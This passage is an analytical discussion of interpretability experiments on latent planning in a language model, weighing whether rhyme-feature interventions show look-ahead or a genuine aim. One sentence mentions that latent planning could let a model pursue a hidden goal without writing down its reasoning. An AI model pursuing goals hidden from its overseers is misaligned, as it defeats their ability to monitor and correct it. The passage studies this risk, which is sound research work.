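If "rabbit" is a likely ending and lines that end in "rabbit" often contain a comparison, then "like" becomes more probable. A network meets both conditions for planning if it computes this by activating "rabbit" and using that activation to strengthen words that could lead up to it. But it may only be estimating how such a poem would continue.

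The interventions still show that a representation of a later word affects the present output, so the evidence for look-ahead survives the objection. But the objection does weaken any inference from planning to an aim. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" suggest that it considers alternatives, but the experiments didn't identify an internal criterion for comparing them and rejecting one. The rhyme features may simply activate both, with the stronger one having more influence on the line.

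The "green" injections are weak evidence that the model doesn't aim to write a good couplet. A writer with that aim would probably notice that "green" doesn't rhyme and choose another word before the end of the line, but the model usually ended the line with "green". The lines that didn't end with "green" could include such corrections. To find out, researchers would have to check how often those lines returned to the original rhyme, and whether the model had represented the conflict between "green" and the rhyme before it did so.

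Even if a model keeps aiming to rhyme throughout a poem, it might have that aim only while predicting the poem, just as it needs Ruth's aim to recover her deposit only while predicting her emails. Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly because it could let a model pursue a hidden goal without writing down its reasoning. The plans they found usually concern the next word or two, and they didn't test for an aim that carries over from one text to another.
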